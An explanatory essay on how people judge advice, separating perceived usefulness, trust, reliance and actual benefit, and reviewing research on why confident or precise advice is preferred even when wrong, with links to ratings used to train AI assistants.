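# When People Find AI Advice Useful but Do Not Trust It, and the Reverse

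## What separates useful advice, trusted advice and followed advice?

People take advice from doctors, colleagues, navigation apps and, increasingly, AI assistants such as ChatGPT. Researchers studied how people receive advice long before AI assistants existed. They have measured whether people find the advice useful, trust the adviser, say they would use that adviser, follow the advice, and end up better off. These usually go together, but when they don't, a single favourable rating can't show which one the person had in mind. This has become a practical problem because AI companies train their assistants partly on people's ratings of answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

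Suppose a woman with high blood pressure asks an AI assistant whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore back. The assistant replies that it isn't sure, because ibuprofen can strain the kidneys and interfere with some blood pressure tablets, and a lot depends on which tablet she takes. It adds that a pharmacist could tell her. She may think this answer is honest but unhelpful, since she still doesn't know whether to take the ibuprofen. If the assistant had replied "yes, that's fine", she might have found the answer more useful and trusted it less. Her opinion of the answer also doesn't settle what she does next. She might take the ibuprofen after the cautious answer because her back hurts, or decide not to take it after the confident one. The effect on her back and kidneys does not depend on what she thought of either answer.

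### Judging the advice and judging the adviser

Perceived usefulness is a person's judgment that advice, or a system, helps with the task at hand. The idea comes from research on office computers in the 1980s, when many managers and professionals were resisting the software their companies had bought. Davis (1989), in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, set out to write questionnaires that would predict which systems people would take up, because most existing measures had not been validated. Davis defined usefulness as how far a person believes that a system would improve their performance at work. Sauro, in *Measuring Usefulness*, reprints the six statements that respondents rate, including "Using [this product] would improve my job performance" and "I would find [this product] useful in my job". The other four cover speed, productivity,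 effectiveness and making the job easier. None covers accuracy or honesty, an omission that is more reasonable for a text editor than for an adviser.

These questionnaires became the core of the technology acceptance model, a theory in which perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use shape a person's intention to use a system, and that intention shapes use. In his first study, Davis found a correlation of 0.63 between perceived usefulness and how much people said they used a system. In his second, he found a correlation of 0.85 between perceived usefulness and how much they expected to use it. (A correlation of 0 means two quantities are unrelated, and 1 means they rise in exact step.) The correlations for ease of use were lower, at 0.45 and 0.59. The model in this form does not include trust, and it relies on people's own reports of what they did or would do.

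The standard account of trust comes from management research. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (this is a different Davis), define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters, and whether or not one can monitor or control them. Vulnerability means having something to lose. On their account the willingness grows out of three beliefs about the other party, along with a general readiness to trust that varies from person to person:

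- Ability is skill in the particular domain. A brilliant analyst may have no gift for handling customers, so a manager can trust the same person with one task and not with another.
- Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it.
- Integrity is keeping to a set of principles that the person who trusts finds acceptable. Consistency alone doesn't suffice, because someone can be consistently selfish.

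Mayer and colleagues illustrate the three beliefs with an employee looking for a mentor. The employee would hesitate to confess a mistake to a manager who has great skill and known integrity but feels no attachment to them. A kind manager without the skill might mention the mistake to the wrong people and damage the employee's career. Each belief can be high while another is low. The woman with the sore back could believe that the assistant is honest and, as far as she can tell, well-meaning, but that it doesn't know much about drugs.

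Researchers define trust in different ways. Gefen, Karahanna and Straub (2003), in *Trust and TAM in Online Shopping*, tabulated more than forty earlier works that defined it as a set of specific beliefs, a general willingness to depend on someone, a feeling of security, or a mixture of these. They defined trust as the beliefs and treated what people intend to do separately, which is clearer for comparing studies. In this usage, trust is the belief that an adviser is able, honest and well-meaning, held while the outcome is still uncertain. The stated wish to use or depend on the adviser is a trusting intention. (Mayer and colleagues would call the willingness trust, and the beliefs grounds for it.) A typical item for trust is "This AI assistant is honest", which Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, put to Reddit users alongside "This AI assistant has my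 best interests in mind".

To measure intentions, Gefen and colleagues asked online shoppers whether they would give a shop their credit card details, and whether they would give it the information it needed to serve them well. Both questions are about an act that carries some risk. Answers can vary a good deal with the act. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people read three AI advisers' answers to everyday moral dilemmas. They then considered new tasks and chose which of the advisers, if any, they would consult, allow to draft a message for their review, or allow to act on their behalf. They turned down all three advisers in 12% of choices about consulting and in 38% of choices about letting one act. Reporting that people "would use" one of these advisers in 88% of cases would therefore be accurate only for consulting.

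### From intention to action and benefit

Reliance is what people do with advice, regardless of what they say about it. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have long distinguished it from trust, and they usually cite a 2004 review of trust in automation by John Lee and Katrina See. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) defines trust as an attitude towards an agent under uncertainty and reliance as a choice about how to behave.

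People commonly rely on others they do not trust. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who cooperates with a distrusted colleague because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any betrayal. The employee appears to trust the colleague but is taking hardly any risk. People also follow advice because they have no other adviser, or because checking it would take more time than the decision is worth. So a record of whether people followed advice cannot replace asking them whether they trusted it.

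People's stated intentions also can't replace a record of what they did. *User Acceptance of Computer Technology* (Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw, 1989) found that perceived usefulness explained more than half of the variation in people's intentions to use a system after 14 weeks. The correlation between intention and use was 0.63, which leaves about 60% of the variation in use unexplained (1 − 0.63²). *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model*, a later study of the same model, measured actual use of an email system instead of users' own reports.

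Conversation logs offer a rougher measure. Biswas and Lin took 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real conversations with AI assistants and used a language model to classify what the user wrote after each answer. A user who asked "What is your source?" was checking, one who disputed the answer was challenging, and one who carried on was accepting. Of the 368,644 messages that followed a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% were checks or challenges. Users did not necessarily trust the other 71.3% of answers, because someone who confirmed an answer with a search engine and came back with the next question would also count as accepting. Biswas and Lin make this point too, and treat their labels as records of visible acts, not private trust.

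Actual benefit is the difference that advice makes to the outcome. No questionnaire item can measure it. A researcher needs a standard outside the person's opinion, such as the correct diagnosis, the true quantity or the time a job took, and a comparison with how people do without the advice. People's use of advice does not always match its benefit. *Predicting User Intentions*, another early test of the acceptance model, starts from the observation that people sometimes do not use systems that could improve their performance. People also sometimes follow wrong advice, which researchers call overreliance.

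### How far an estimate moves

Psychologists use a standard experiment called the judge-adviser system to measure how much people rely on advice, not just whether they do. One participant, the judge, first estimates some quantity, such as the number of sweets in a jar. The judge then sees an estimate from an adviser, who may be a person, a computer or invented by the experimenter, and gives a final estimate. Experimenters often pay for accuracy, so judges who ignore good advice or follow bad advice earn less.

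The first estimate matters because of what a final answer alone would hide. If the adviser offers 140 and the judge finishes at 140, the judge may have followed the advice or may have thought 140 from the start. With both estimates in hand the experimenter can work out the weight of advice, which is how far the judge moved towards the adviser as a share of the distance between them:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

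If a judge first guesses 100, sees advice of 140 and settles on 110, the judge has moved 10 out of a possible 40. The weight of advice is therefore 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25. A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the judge adopted it fully.

The same weight can reduce or increase a judge's error. If the jar holds 130 sweets, the judge's error fell from 30 to 20, and moving further would have reduced it more. If the jar holds 95, the error rose from 5 to 15. The weight is 0.25 in both cases because the formula does not include the true number. The best weight depends on who guesses more accurately. When judge and adviser are equally accurate on average and make unrelated mistakes, the best weight is 0.5, because their errors then partly cancel. With a poor adviser, the best weight is close to 0.

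The measure is undefined when the advice matches the judge's first guess, because the formula then divides by zero. It can also give extreme values when the two are close. For example, a judge who goes from 100 to 106 after advice of 102 scores 3. Researchers commonly drop such cases or cap the score at 1. Averaging the scores can hide differences in how judges treated the advice. If four judges average 0.25, each may have moved a quarter of the way toward the advice, or one may have adopted it fully while the other three ignored it.

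More important for comparing trust with reliance, an experimenter cannot tell from the weight why a judge moved. A judge who thinks highly of the adviser may barely move because she knows a lot about sweets, while one with no opinion of the adviser may move halfway because two guesses seem better than one. To learn whether judges trusted the adviser or found the advice useful, the experimenter has to ask about each separately.

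### Do people tell usefulness and trust apart?

These distinctions matter little unless people judge each quality separately, rather than repeating one overall judgment, roughly "I like it". Gefen and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that people do judge them separately. They surveyed 213 business students who had bought books or CDs online, and asked about the last shop each had used. The questionnaire covered eight concepts, including usefulness and trust. The researchers then tested whether a model with eight separate concepts fitted the answers better than models that merged any two of them. A merger counted as a worse fit if it raised the measure of misfit by about 16 points, and every merger raised it by more than 300. The students' judgments of whether a shop's website was useful and whether they trusted the shop were therefore statistically distinct.

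The average scores also differed. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral, usefulness averaged 4.28 and trust 3.15. The customers were experienced, with about seven online purchases each over the previous year, yet on average they did not quite agree that the shop they had just bought from was trustworthy. The gap of 1.13 points may partly reflect that some statements are easier to agree with than others. But it fits the idea that people will buy from a seller they trust only moderately when little is at stake. Gefen and colleagues chose books and CDs because buying them requires little trust.

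Trust and perceived usefulness are separate, but the first can contribute to the second. Gefen and colleagues also found that shoppers who trusted the shop more found its website more useful, and that trust and ease of use together accounted for 53% of the variation in perceived usefulness. They argue that much of a shopping site's usefulness depends on what happens after the visit. A search page can work well, but the visit is wasted if the seller never sends the book. The same reasoning applies to advice that people cannot check on the spot. An answer about ibuprofen is useful only if it is right, so a woman who doubts the source has reason to doubt that the answer is useful. A recipe suggestion is different because she can taste the result that evening.

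The survey cannot show whether trust led students to find the site useful or the reverse, because every student answered all the questions at one sitting. The researchers assumed, based on their theory, that trust influenced usefulness. But a student whose books always arrived on time may have found the site useful first and then concluded that the seller was honest.

Another weakness of trust questionnaires is that their wording often overlaps with usefulness. Mao and colleagues, who adapted a widely used set of items, measured belief in an AI assistant's ability partly by asking whether it was "capable of providing helpful information", and belief in its benevolence partly by asking whether it was "attentive to what would be helpful for me". Anyone who found the assistant helpful would tend to agree with both. Ratings of ability also correlated more strongly with ratings of the assistant's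 intelligence (0.65), which is not part of trust, than with ratings of its benevolence (0.51), which is. Combining ability, integrity and benevolence into one trust score would hide this difference.

It is also unclear what people mean when they call software honest. Mayer and colleagues limited their definition of trust to parties that a person perceives as acting with a will of their own. Gefen and colleagues went further and left trust in technology out of their study, arguing that a technology can be capable and reliable but has no integrity or benevolence. The students in their study were rating the company behind the website. Users of an AI assistant will answer the same items, but it is hard to know whether they have in mind the program, the firm that made it, or nothing definite. In Mao and colleagues' study, the average score for benevolence was 4.14 out of 7, almost exactly neutral,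 compared with 5.40 for ability. Many respondents may not have known how to answer the benevolence items.

### Why ratings tend to move together

The halo effect is the tendency to let a general impression of someone influence judgments of their separate qualities. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named it in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character agreed more closely than was plausible. In a survey about an AI assistant, a user who likes the assistant's manner might rate it highly for helpfulness, honesty and expertise without assessing any of them. Another user who finds it irritating might give it low ratings on all three. The ratings would then rise and fall together across the sample, even if the qualities were unrelated.

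The experiment by Mao and colleagues shows why a correlation between two ratings doesn't establish that one causes the other. They showed 270 American Reddit users an AI assistant beside a post about COVID-19 vaccines, randomly assigning each person to see either a summary alone or a summary, topic tags and a fact-check. Of the 139 people who saw all three functions, 134 later recalled more than one. The extra functions clearly raised ratings of how many things the assistant could do, but they did not reliably raise any of the three trust ratings. Yet across the whole sample, people who thought the assistant could do more also trusted it more, with correlations of 0.48 for ability, 0.40 for benevolence and 0.36 for integrity.

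A halo effect would explain this. Participants who liked the assistant would have rated it highly on everything, and adding two functions would have changed what people saw without making them like it more. Mao and colleagues allow for something similar when they list "unmeasured general evaluations" among their study's limits, along with the fact that all the ratings came from one questionnaire. But a larger sample might also have revealed a small real effect on perceived ability, since the estimate was positive and narrowly missed significance even before the correction for multiple tests. The study also did not measure perceived usefulness, and an assistant that visibly does more things is not necessarily more useful to someone reading a single post. The experiment does show that a correlation between two favourable ratings is poor evidence that raising one would raise the other.

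The halo effect pulls all the ratings in one direction, which hides cases where usefulness and trust differ, so these cases will be the exception in survey data. But even when the correlation is high, many individuals can differ from the pattern. For example, ability and benevolence correlate at 0.51, yet if both judgments follow a bell curve, about a third of people give an above-average rating on one and a below-average rating on the other.

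In a small pilot study, people rated one AI assistant more helpful than another but, on average, did not trust it more. Abu-raddaha, Bellaire and colleagues (2026), in *Botson*, built a low-cost humanoid robot that talked and gestured, and ran it on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. Six people worked on a five-by-five crossword with help from the robot and from a voice-only version of ChatGPT that used the same model. They rated the voice assistant's helpfulness at an average of 4.33 out of 5 and the robot's at 2.83. When asked which they trusted more to give correct or useful answers, their average response was 3.00, the midpoint between the two.

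A sensible explanation for the split is that participants may have found the robot less helpful than ChatGPT without thinking it a less reliable source. The same model produced both sets of answers, so they had no strong reason to think one more accurate. But the robot had a mechanical voice, required a button press to start a conversation, and was instructed to keep its replies to about 30 words. Participants said that conversation with ChatGPT flowed better.

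Six people are far too few to show that this happens in general, and an average of 3.00 may hide strong preferences in opposite directions. The researchers did not report how many clues people solved with each assistant, so the ratings cannot be compared with how much each one actually helped. Their trust question also asked about "correct" or "useful" together, so a participant who thought the robot just as accurate but less useful could not give a single answer.

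## Why do people prefer confident or precise advice that may be wrong?

Ratings of advice tend to rise and fall together, so researchers learn more from experiments that change one feature of the advice and keep the rest the same. For decades, they have run such experiments on how precise an estimate is and how confident the adviser sounds. Precision and confidence can each make advice seem better when people receive it, without making it correct.

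### Narrow ranges and wide ones

In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) asked people to rank estimates of quantities such as the number of United Nations member countries in 1987. *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) describes that example. People saw two estimates, "140–150" and "50–300", learned that the correct answer was 159, and said which estimate was better. Ninety percent preferred the narrow range, although only the wide one contains 159.

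The people who chose the narrow range were not misled, since they already knew that it didn't contain the correct answer. Their choice is also easy to defend. Someone who needed a single number and took the middle of the narrow range would have used 145, which is 14 away from the correct answer of 159. The middle of the wide range is 175, which is 16 away. The wide range contains the answer mostly because it excludes so few numbers.

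Yaniv and Foster explain such choices as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. They measure accuracy by comparing the error with the width of the range:

normalized error = |t − m| ÷ g

Here t is the true answer, m is the midpoint of the range and g is its width. A result of 0.5 or less means the range contains the true answer. Dividing by the width penalizes a miss more when the adviser claimed more precision. The midpoints of "120–140" and "130–132" are about equally far from the true answer of 159, but the normalized errors are about 1.5 and 14.

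Widening a range reduces its normalized error and also makes it less informative. In Yaniv and Foster's model the two effects add up, and informativeness can be any function that falls steadily as the range widens. The natural logarithm is a simple choice, because doubling the width then costs the same amount whether the range grows from 5 to 10 or from 100 to 200. With that choice, each estimate gets a score, and lower is better:

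score = |t − m| ÷ g + α ln g

The number α stands for how much a person cares about informativeness. For the two estimates of UN membership, the scores are:

- **140–150:** 14 ÷ 10 + α ln 10 = 1.4 + 2.303α
- **50–300:** 16 ÷ 250 + α ln 250 = 0.064 + 5.521α

A person prefers the narrow estimate when 1.4 + 2.303α is less than 0.064 + 5.521α, that is, when α is greater than 1.336 ÷ 3.219, or about 0.42. A person who cared only about accuracy would have an α of 0 and choose the wide range. On this version of the model, nine people in ten therefore had an α above 0.42.

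The formula also implies that anyone with an α above 0.5 would prefer a range that falls slightly short of the truth to the same range widened enough to include it. For a given midpoint, the score is lowest when the width equals the error divided by α, which makes the normalized error equal α. A range contains the truth only if its normalized error is 0.5 or less, so when α is above 0.5, the range with the lowest score misses the truth.

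People do not always prefer the more precise estimate. In *Judgement, Graininess and Categories*, an earlier version of the work, Yaniv and Foster (1990) asked people to imagine being a senator who gets quick estimates from two aides. One aide puts federal spending on education at $20–40 billion, the other at $18–20 billion, and the true figure is $22.5 billion. The narrow range is ten times as precise, but it misses the true figure by more than its own width, so the same formula favours the wider estimate unless α is above about 0.60.

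The two tasks also measured different things. Asking which estimate is "better" measures approval, meaning any favourable rating of an answer. Yaniv and Foster asked the participants imagining themselves as senators which aide was more credible and which they would rather consult in future. These questions are closer to measuring trust and trusting intention. Their model predicted people's choices in that task too, so a preference for informative answers can extend to the person who gave them.

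### Why advisers give ranges that are too narrow

Advisers also seem to prefer precise answers that may be wrong. In their 1997 paper, Yaniv and Foster asked 43 people for ranges that they were 95% sure contained the answers to 42 general-knowledge questions, such as the height of Mount Everest. The ranges contained the answer only 43% of the time. To reach 95%, the typical person would have needed ranges 17 times as wide, and even the best would have needed ranges five times as wide. An estimate of 200 to 260 million for the population of the United States would become 80 to 380 million if made five times as wide, and would start below zero if made 17 times as wide.

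When Yaniv and Foster demonstrated this in class, students often objected that such wide estimates would be worthless. The students' own narrow ranges were still somewhat informative, because within each person's answers, wider ranges went with larger errors. The average correlations were between 0.71 and 0.82 across three ways of asking. Yaniv and Foster therefore suggest reading a range as a sign of the likely size of the error. If a friend says something happened "in the 1920s", the true date may well fall outside that decade but probably isn't a century away.

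Advisers also have an incentive to be precise because listeners can tell at once whether an estimate is informative, but usually get evidence of its accuracy only later. An adviser who gives a narrow range gets credit immediately and may never be corrected if the range is wrong.

People will even give more precise answers than they think are justified. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let people choose how precise to make their answers. Those who knew little about a question could not find an answer that was both informative and likely to be right, and they often chose the informative one despite having low confidence in it. People could avoid this conflict when they were allowed to answer "don't know", so some precise wrong answers result from how the question is asked.

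In *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author argue that giving a narrow answer that may be wrong often isn't a mistake, because people who are uncertain reasonably want their guess to be precise enough to be useful. If a friend asks when you'll arrive for dinner, "5:30ish" is a better answer than "between 5 and 8", even though it is more likely to be wrong. A reader of the essay replied that this doesn't excuse people whom a researcher has specifically asked for a 90% range, since they are free to widen it and don't. The essay explains why people give narrow answers in conversation, but the objection holds for anyone who needs to take the stated confidence literally, such as a manager setting aside money for delays.

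People also draw conclusions from the units of an estimate. In an experiment by Zhang and Schwarz (2012), consumers read an estimate of when a project would finish, then gave the earliest and latest dates they thought it might actually finish. They gave a narrower range when the estimate was in finer units, such as "365 days" instead of "1 year", although the two mean the same. The finer units made them more confident that the estimate was accurate.

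Precision can backfire with people who know the field. In *Better Sure than Safe?*, Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken (2004) studied how software developers estimate the hours a project will take. In related work, Jørgensen compared different kinds of overprecise estimate. Software professionals saw an inaccurate estimate of, say, 975 hours rather than 1,000 as a sign of low competence. But they thought better of developers who gave overly narrow ranges, even when they knew the actual hours had fallen outside the range. Perhaps they knew from experience that nobody can predict a project to the nearest 25 hours, but saw a narrow range as a sign that the developer had the task under control.

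### The confidence heuristic

An adviser can also express certainty directly, for example by saying that a stock has a 90% chance of rising. The confidence heuristic is the rule of thumb that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) ran three experiments to test whether people use this heuristic, asking college students to compare two fictional financial advisers.

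Two advisers each gave the chances that 24 stocks would go up. They agreed on the direction of every stock, were right on 18 of the 24, and differed only in confidence. One was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that the adviser's stated confidence roughly matched how often the predictions were right. The other's stated confidence was about 15 percentage points higher, so a 65% chance became 80%. *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), a Wake Forest University press release, reports that about two thirds of the students in the experiments said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser.

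Students also thought that the overconfident adviser knew more, and in the third experiment his confidence affected how many correct calls they thought he had made. Both judgments were related to which adviser they preferred. The students had formed a mistaken belief about ability, one of the three beliefs that make up trust. Their choice of whom to hire was consistent with that belief, and was not just a preference for a more pleasant manner over a better record.

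Price and Stone themselves raised another explanation, that people may score advisers stock by stock. Suppose that the calibrated adviser says 75% for every stock, the overconfident one says 90%, and 18 of the 24 stocks rise. (The advisers in the experiments varied their figures.) Someone scoring this way would mark the overconfident adviser higher on the 18 stocks that rose, because 90% looks closer to what happened.

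The overconfident adviser still comes out ahead when the misses are averaged. That adviser is off by 10 points on 18 stocks and by 90 points on six, for an average of 30, while the calibrated adviser averages 37.5. Squaring each miss before averaging gives large misses more weight, and the calibrated adviser then does better (1,875 against 2,100). Forecasting researchers use squared scores because forecasters get the best expected score by stating exactly what they believe. Few people choosing a financial adviser do that arithmetic, and simpler scoring methods reward exaggerated confidence.

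People can notice good calibration without counting it as expertise. In one part of the study by Jørgensen and colleagues, two hypothetical developers gave the same estimates, but one accurately said he was 60% confident and the other inaccurately said 90%. *Bosses Prefer Overconfident Managers*, a blog post about the results, reports that respondents said by 23 to 3 that the calibrated developer knew more about the uncertainty, but favoured the overconfident developer by 15 to 11 when asked who knew more about the task. The 15 to 11 split could easily arise by chance, so it doesn't show a preference for overconfidence, but most respondents still didn't credit the calibrated developer with knowing more about the task. One developer said that he avoided very wide ranges because people would take them as a complete lack of competence.

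The stock experiments don't show how trust, confidence and reliance are related, because the students never had to act on the advice. Sniezek and Van Swol studied all three in a judge-adviser experiment published in 2001. According to *Trust is a two way street*, they found that judges who trusted their advisers more were more likely to take the advice and felt more confident after using it. But the advisers stated their natural level of confidence, and Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) point out in *Cheap talk and credibility* that this confidence happened to correlate with accuracy. The advisers also earned rewards when the judges were right, and both sides knew it. The judges therefore had good reason to trust a confident adviser, so the experiment can't show how they would have treated confidence that was unrelated to accuracy.

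### Being unsure and giving a range

Many researchers concluded from work like this that people dislike uncertainty and that advisers should hide it. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, argued that earlier studies had confused advisers who sound unsure with advice that describes an uncertain future. They ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants, who forecast an uncertain event after receiving advice. Participants rated the quality of the advice in nine studies and chose between advisers in the other two.

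Participants gave lower ratings to advisers who hedged by saying they were "not sure", as the confidence heuristic predicts. But they did not mark down advisers who gave a range of outcomes, stated a numerical probability, or said that one result was "more likely" than another. When they had to choose, more participants picked the adviser whose advice was uncertain. However, they disliked it when an otherwise confident adviser added "probably", according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*.

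The difference may be that "not sure" describes the adviser, while "a 70% chance" describes the event. A listener who hears "not sure" learns that the adviser may lack knowledge, but not how likely the event is. A probability can show that the adviser has thought about what could go wrong. "Probably" falls in between, because it weakens the advice without indicating by how much. This would also explain why people can reject "50–300" as an estimate of the number of UN members and still accept ranges in forecasts. Basketball scores vary from game to game, but UN membership was a fact anyone could look up, so a very wide range showed ignorance.

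These results covered ratings and choices of adviser, but people may admire careful advice without following it. Gaertig and Simmons therefore measured reliance in a second set of experiments, *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice…?* (2023), which included 12 studies and 17,615 participants. In most of them, people predicted the results of upcoming games, such as the total points in an American football match, and then saw a prediction from a statistical model or a human adviser. Half saw only a best guess, such as 45 points. The others also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In most studies, participants then chose whether to submit their own number or the adviser's, and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

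In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more often when it included the range. Some of these differences were not statistically reliable, so the safest conclusion is that an honest range did not reduce reliance and sometimes increased it. The pattern held when the advice was poor, when people could see the adviser's past performance, and in two studies that measured how much weight people gave the advice rather than which of two numbers they chose. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that a range may be persuasive because it lets people check their own guess. Someone who predicted 70 points and learns that 30 to 60 is likely has a reason to doubt their prediction.

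The design also explains why this result doesn't contradict Yaniv and Foster. Their participants had to choose between a narrow range and a wide one, so the more cautious answer was less informative. In the 2023 studies everyone received the same best guess, and the range was added to it. Its width came from past data, betting odds or published models. An adviser who made up a range, or gave one so wide that it excluded almost nothing, might not fare as well.

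Gaertig and Simmons did not ask those participants whether they trusted the adviser, but they cite two studies that did measure trust. In a 2016 study by Joslyn and LeClerc, people trusted climate projections more when they included a 90% range. A 2020 study by van der Bles and colleagues found no loss of trust in a scientific source that gave numerical ranges. Stating uncertainty in numbers therefore seems compatible with approval, trust and reliance, at least for forecasts that people already expect to be uncertain.

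The confidence heuristic also doesn't apply equally to everyone. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems whose obvious answers are wrong. People with low scores took high confidence as a sign of expertise. People with high scores tended to take it as a sign of incompetence and rated moderately confident forecasters as more expert, unless near-certainty made sense in the situation. These results held for financial advice, product performance and sports.

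In Price and Stone's third experiment, students with a greater need for cognition, or enjoyment of hard thinking, were more likely to prefer the overconfident adviser. Enjoying thought is different from checking one's first answer, and only the second seems to protect people from this preference. Palmeira and Heath found that people saw more expertise in advisers whose confidence varied from one prediction to the next. An adviser could seem more expert even with lower average confidence, if her confidence varied more. Someone who is 90% sure of one stock and 55% sure of another appears to be judging each case, while someone who is 90% sure of everything may be expressing confidence out of habit.

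### What happens when people can check

Confident advisers might still lose credibility over time if people eventually find out who was right. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues tested this in 2007 and 2008 with made-up eyewitness testimony. An error damaged a confident witness's credibility much more than a hesitant one's. They proposed that people first assume confidence is justified, then, once they have evidence, judge speakers by how well their confidence matches their accuracy. Sah and colleagues call this the calibration hypothesis. They set out to learn why it held for eyewitnesses but not for Price and Stone's students, who preferred the overconfident adviser although they too saw how each stock turned out.

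In their first study, 184 people estimated strangers' weights from photographs of the head and shoulders. After each estimate they saw advice such as "Your advisor is 65% confident that the person's weight is between 90–99 lbs". They could then revise their estimate, and more accurate answers improved their chances of winning $100. Each person had one of four fictional advisers, who was either confident (95% on average) or unconfident (30%), and either right on all of the first five photographs or wrong on all five. Participants learned the true weight after each of these photographs. For the next five, every adviser gave correct advice without stating a confidence level, and participants received no feedback.

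Participants then rated the adviser on six statements, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a credibility score from 1 to 5. The statements included "I trusted my advisor" and "My advisor was competent", but also "I liked my advisor" and "I took my advisor's advice". The score therefore mixes trust with liking and self-reported reliance.

Participants found accurate advisers more credible when they were confident (4.00) than when they were unconfident (3.67), but found inaccurate advisers less credible when they were confident (2.23 against 2.84). This supports the calibration hypothesis. In the last five photographs, the weight of advice was 84% for advisers who had been accurate, meaning that participants moved their answers 84% of the way towards the advice. It was still 54% for advisers who had been wrong five times in a row. The adviser's earlier confidence made no reliable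 difference to this weight. Participants had been shown only a face, and they knew that the adviser had seen the whole body.

Few real advisers fail as obviously as one who is wrong five times in a row after claiming 95% confidence. If those claims were well calibrated and the mistakes were independent, such a streak would happen about three times in ten million. The overconfidence in the stock experiments was much harder to spot, because the adviser was usually right and exaggerated by only about 15 points. Sah and colleagues mention this difference and add that Price and Stone's students did not have to make their own forecasts and apparently had no money at stake, so they may have paid less attention to who was right.

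The second study varied how easily people could check the adviser's accuracy. It had 377 participants, five photographs and the same four kinds of adviser. One group learned after each photograph whether the adviser had been right, and another group never did. A third group could buy this information for one lottery ticket, half the most they could win on a photograph. The table gives average scores where the adviser's accuracy or confidence made a reliable difference.

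| Feedback | Credibility, accurate vs inaccurate | Credibility, confident vs unconfident | Weight of advice, accurate vs inaccurate | Weight of advice, confident vs unconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 4.34 vs 2.69 | no reliable difference | 0.82 vs 0.53 | no reliable difference |
| None | no reliable difference | 3.54 vs 3.20 | no reliable difference | 0.93 vs 0.60 |
| Costly | 3.35 vs 3.06 | no reliable difference | no reliable difference | 0.77 vs 0.54 |

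When feedback was free, accuracy determined both what people thought of the adviser and how closely they followed the advice. Confident advisers who were wrong again had the lowest credibility, at 2.39. Without feedback, people could judge advisers only by their confidence, so they rated confident advisers somewhat higher and adopted their estimates almost completely.

When feedback was costly, participants' credibility ratings depended on advisers' accuracy and not on their confidence, but confidence determined how far participants moved their estimates towards the advice. This gap between trust and reliance was clearest among people who never bought feedback. They gave their advisers low credibility ratings whether or not the advice was accurate, yet they moved 83% of the way towards confident advisers and only 42% of the way towards unconfident ones. Among people who bought feedback, confidence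 had no effect on the weight they gave advice. This comparison is weaker evidence than the table, because participants chose whether to buy feedback, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

The group without feedback showed a similar gap. Participants rated the credibility of confident, accurate advisers at 3.54 when they could not see the advisers' record and 4.41 when they could, but the weight of advice was about the same, at 0.89 and 0.84. People hesitated to call an unproven adviser credible, but followed the advice as if they knew the record was good. Across the whole second study, the correlation between credibility and the weight of advice was only 0.20.

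Sah and colleagues suggest that people may not realize how much an adviser's confidence sways them. They also consider a less puzzling explanation, that participants had no other source. Someone who has seen only a person's face can sensibly use an estimate from an adviser who has seen the whole person, without thinking highly of the adviser.

Confidence also discouraged checking. Only 35% of people with a confident adviser bought feedback at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one. People are therefore less likely to buy the feedback that would expose an adviser's exaggeration. Declining to pay was not necessarily foolish, since feedback cost one ticket, half the most a photograph could earn, and could only help with later photographs.

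### When confidence is a good guide

Following a confident adviser is reasonable if she is more often right when she sounds sure. Suppose an adviser is right 60 times out of 100. She sounds sure on 48 of the 60 occasions when she is right, and on 16 of the 40 when she is wrong. So 75% of her 64 sure answers are right, compared with 33% of her 36 unsure ones. A listener who follows her when she sounds sure and looks elsewhere when she doesn't can do better than one who ignores her tone.

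If the adviser then learns that clients prefer certainty and starts to sound sure every time, her confident answers will be right only 60% of the time. A listener who still expects them to be right 75% of the time will rely on her too much. Her knowledge hasn't changed, but listeners can no longer use her tone to tell which answers are more likely to be right. A similar problem can arise even with honest advisers when a listener compares them, because some people sound surer than others about everything.

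Many advisers have a reason to exaggerate. Sah and colleagues note that professionals often earn money when clients buy or follow their advice, whether or not it is accurate. Van Zant (2021) examines whether advisers deliberately express more confidence than people who make the same judgments in private, and notes that a common explanation for overconfident advice is that people seldom hold advisers to account for it. *Trust is a two way street* says that people use the confidence heuristic even though the link between confidence and accuracy is weak to nonexistent. Confidence and accuracy did go together in some of the experiments that Sah and colleagues review, so this description of the link is too strong as a general rule. The link depends on the subject, what the adviser gains, and how often the adviser hears about mistakes. Weather forecasters learn every day whether it rained, while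 a management consultant's prediction may be too vague, or take too many years, for anyone to check.

People who rate an answer as soon as they read it, as many of those who help train AI assistants do, often have no feedback on its accuracy, like some of Sah and colleagues' participants. The woman with the sore back is in the same position. If she hears "yes, that's fine", takes the ibuprofen and feels better, she learns that it eased the pain but not whether it was safe with her blood pressure tablets, because strain on the kidneys may cause no symptoms she would notice. She may keep her good opinion of the adviser who gave the confident answer, even if that answer was wrong.

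## When do people use a source they distrust, or trust one they do not follow?

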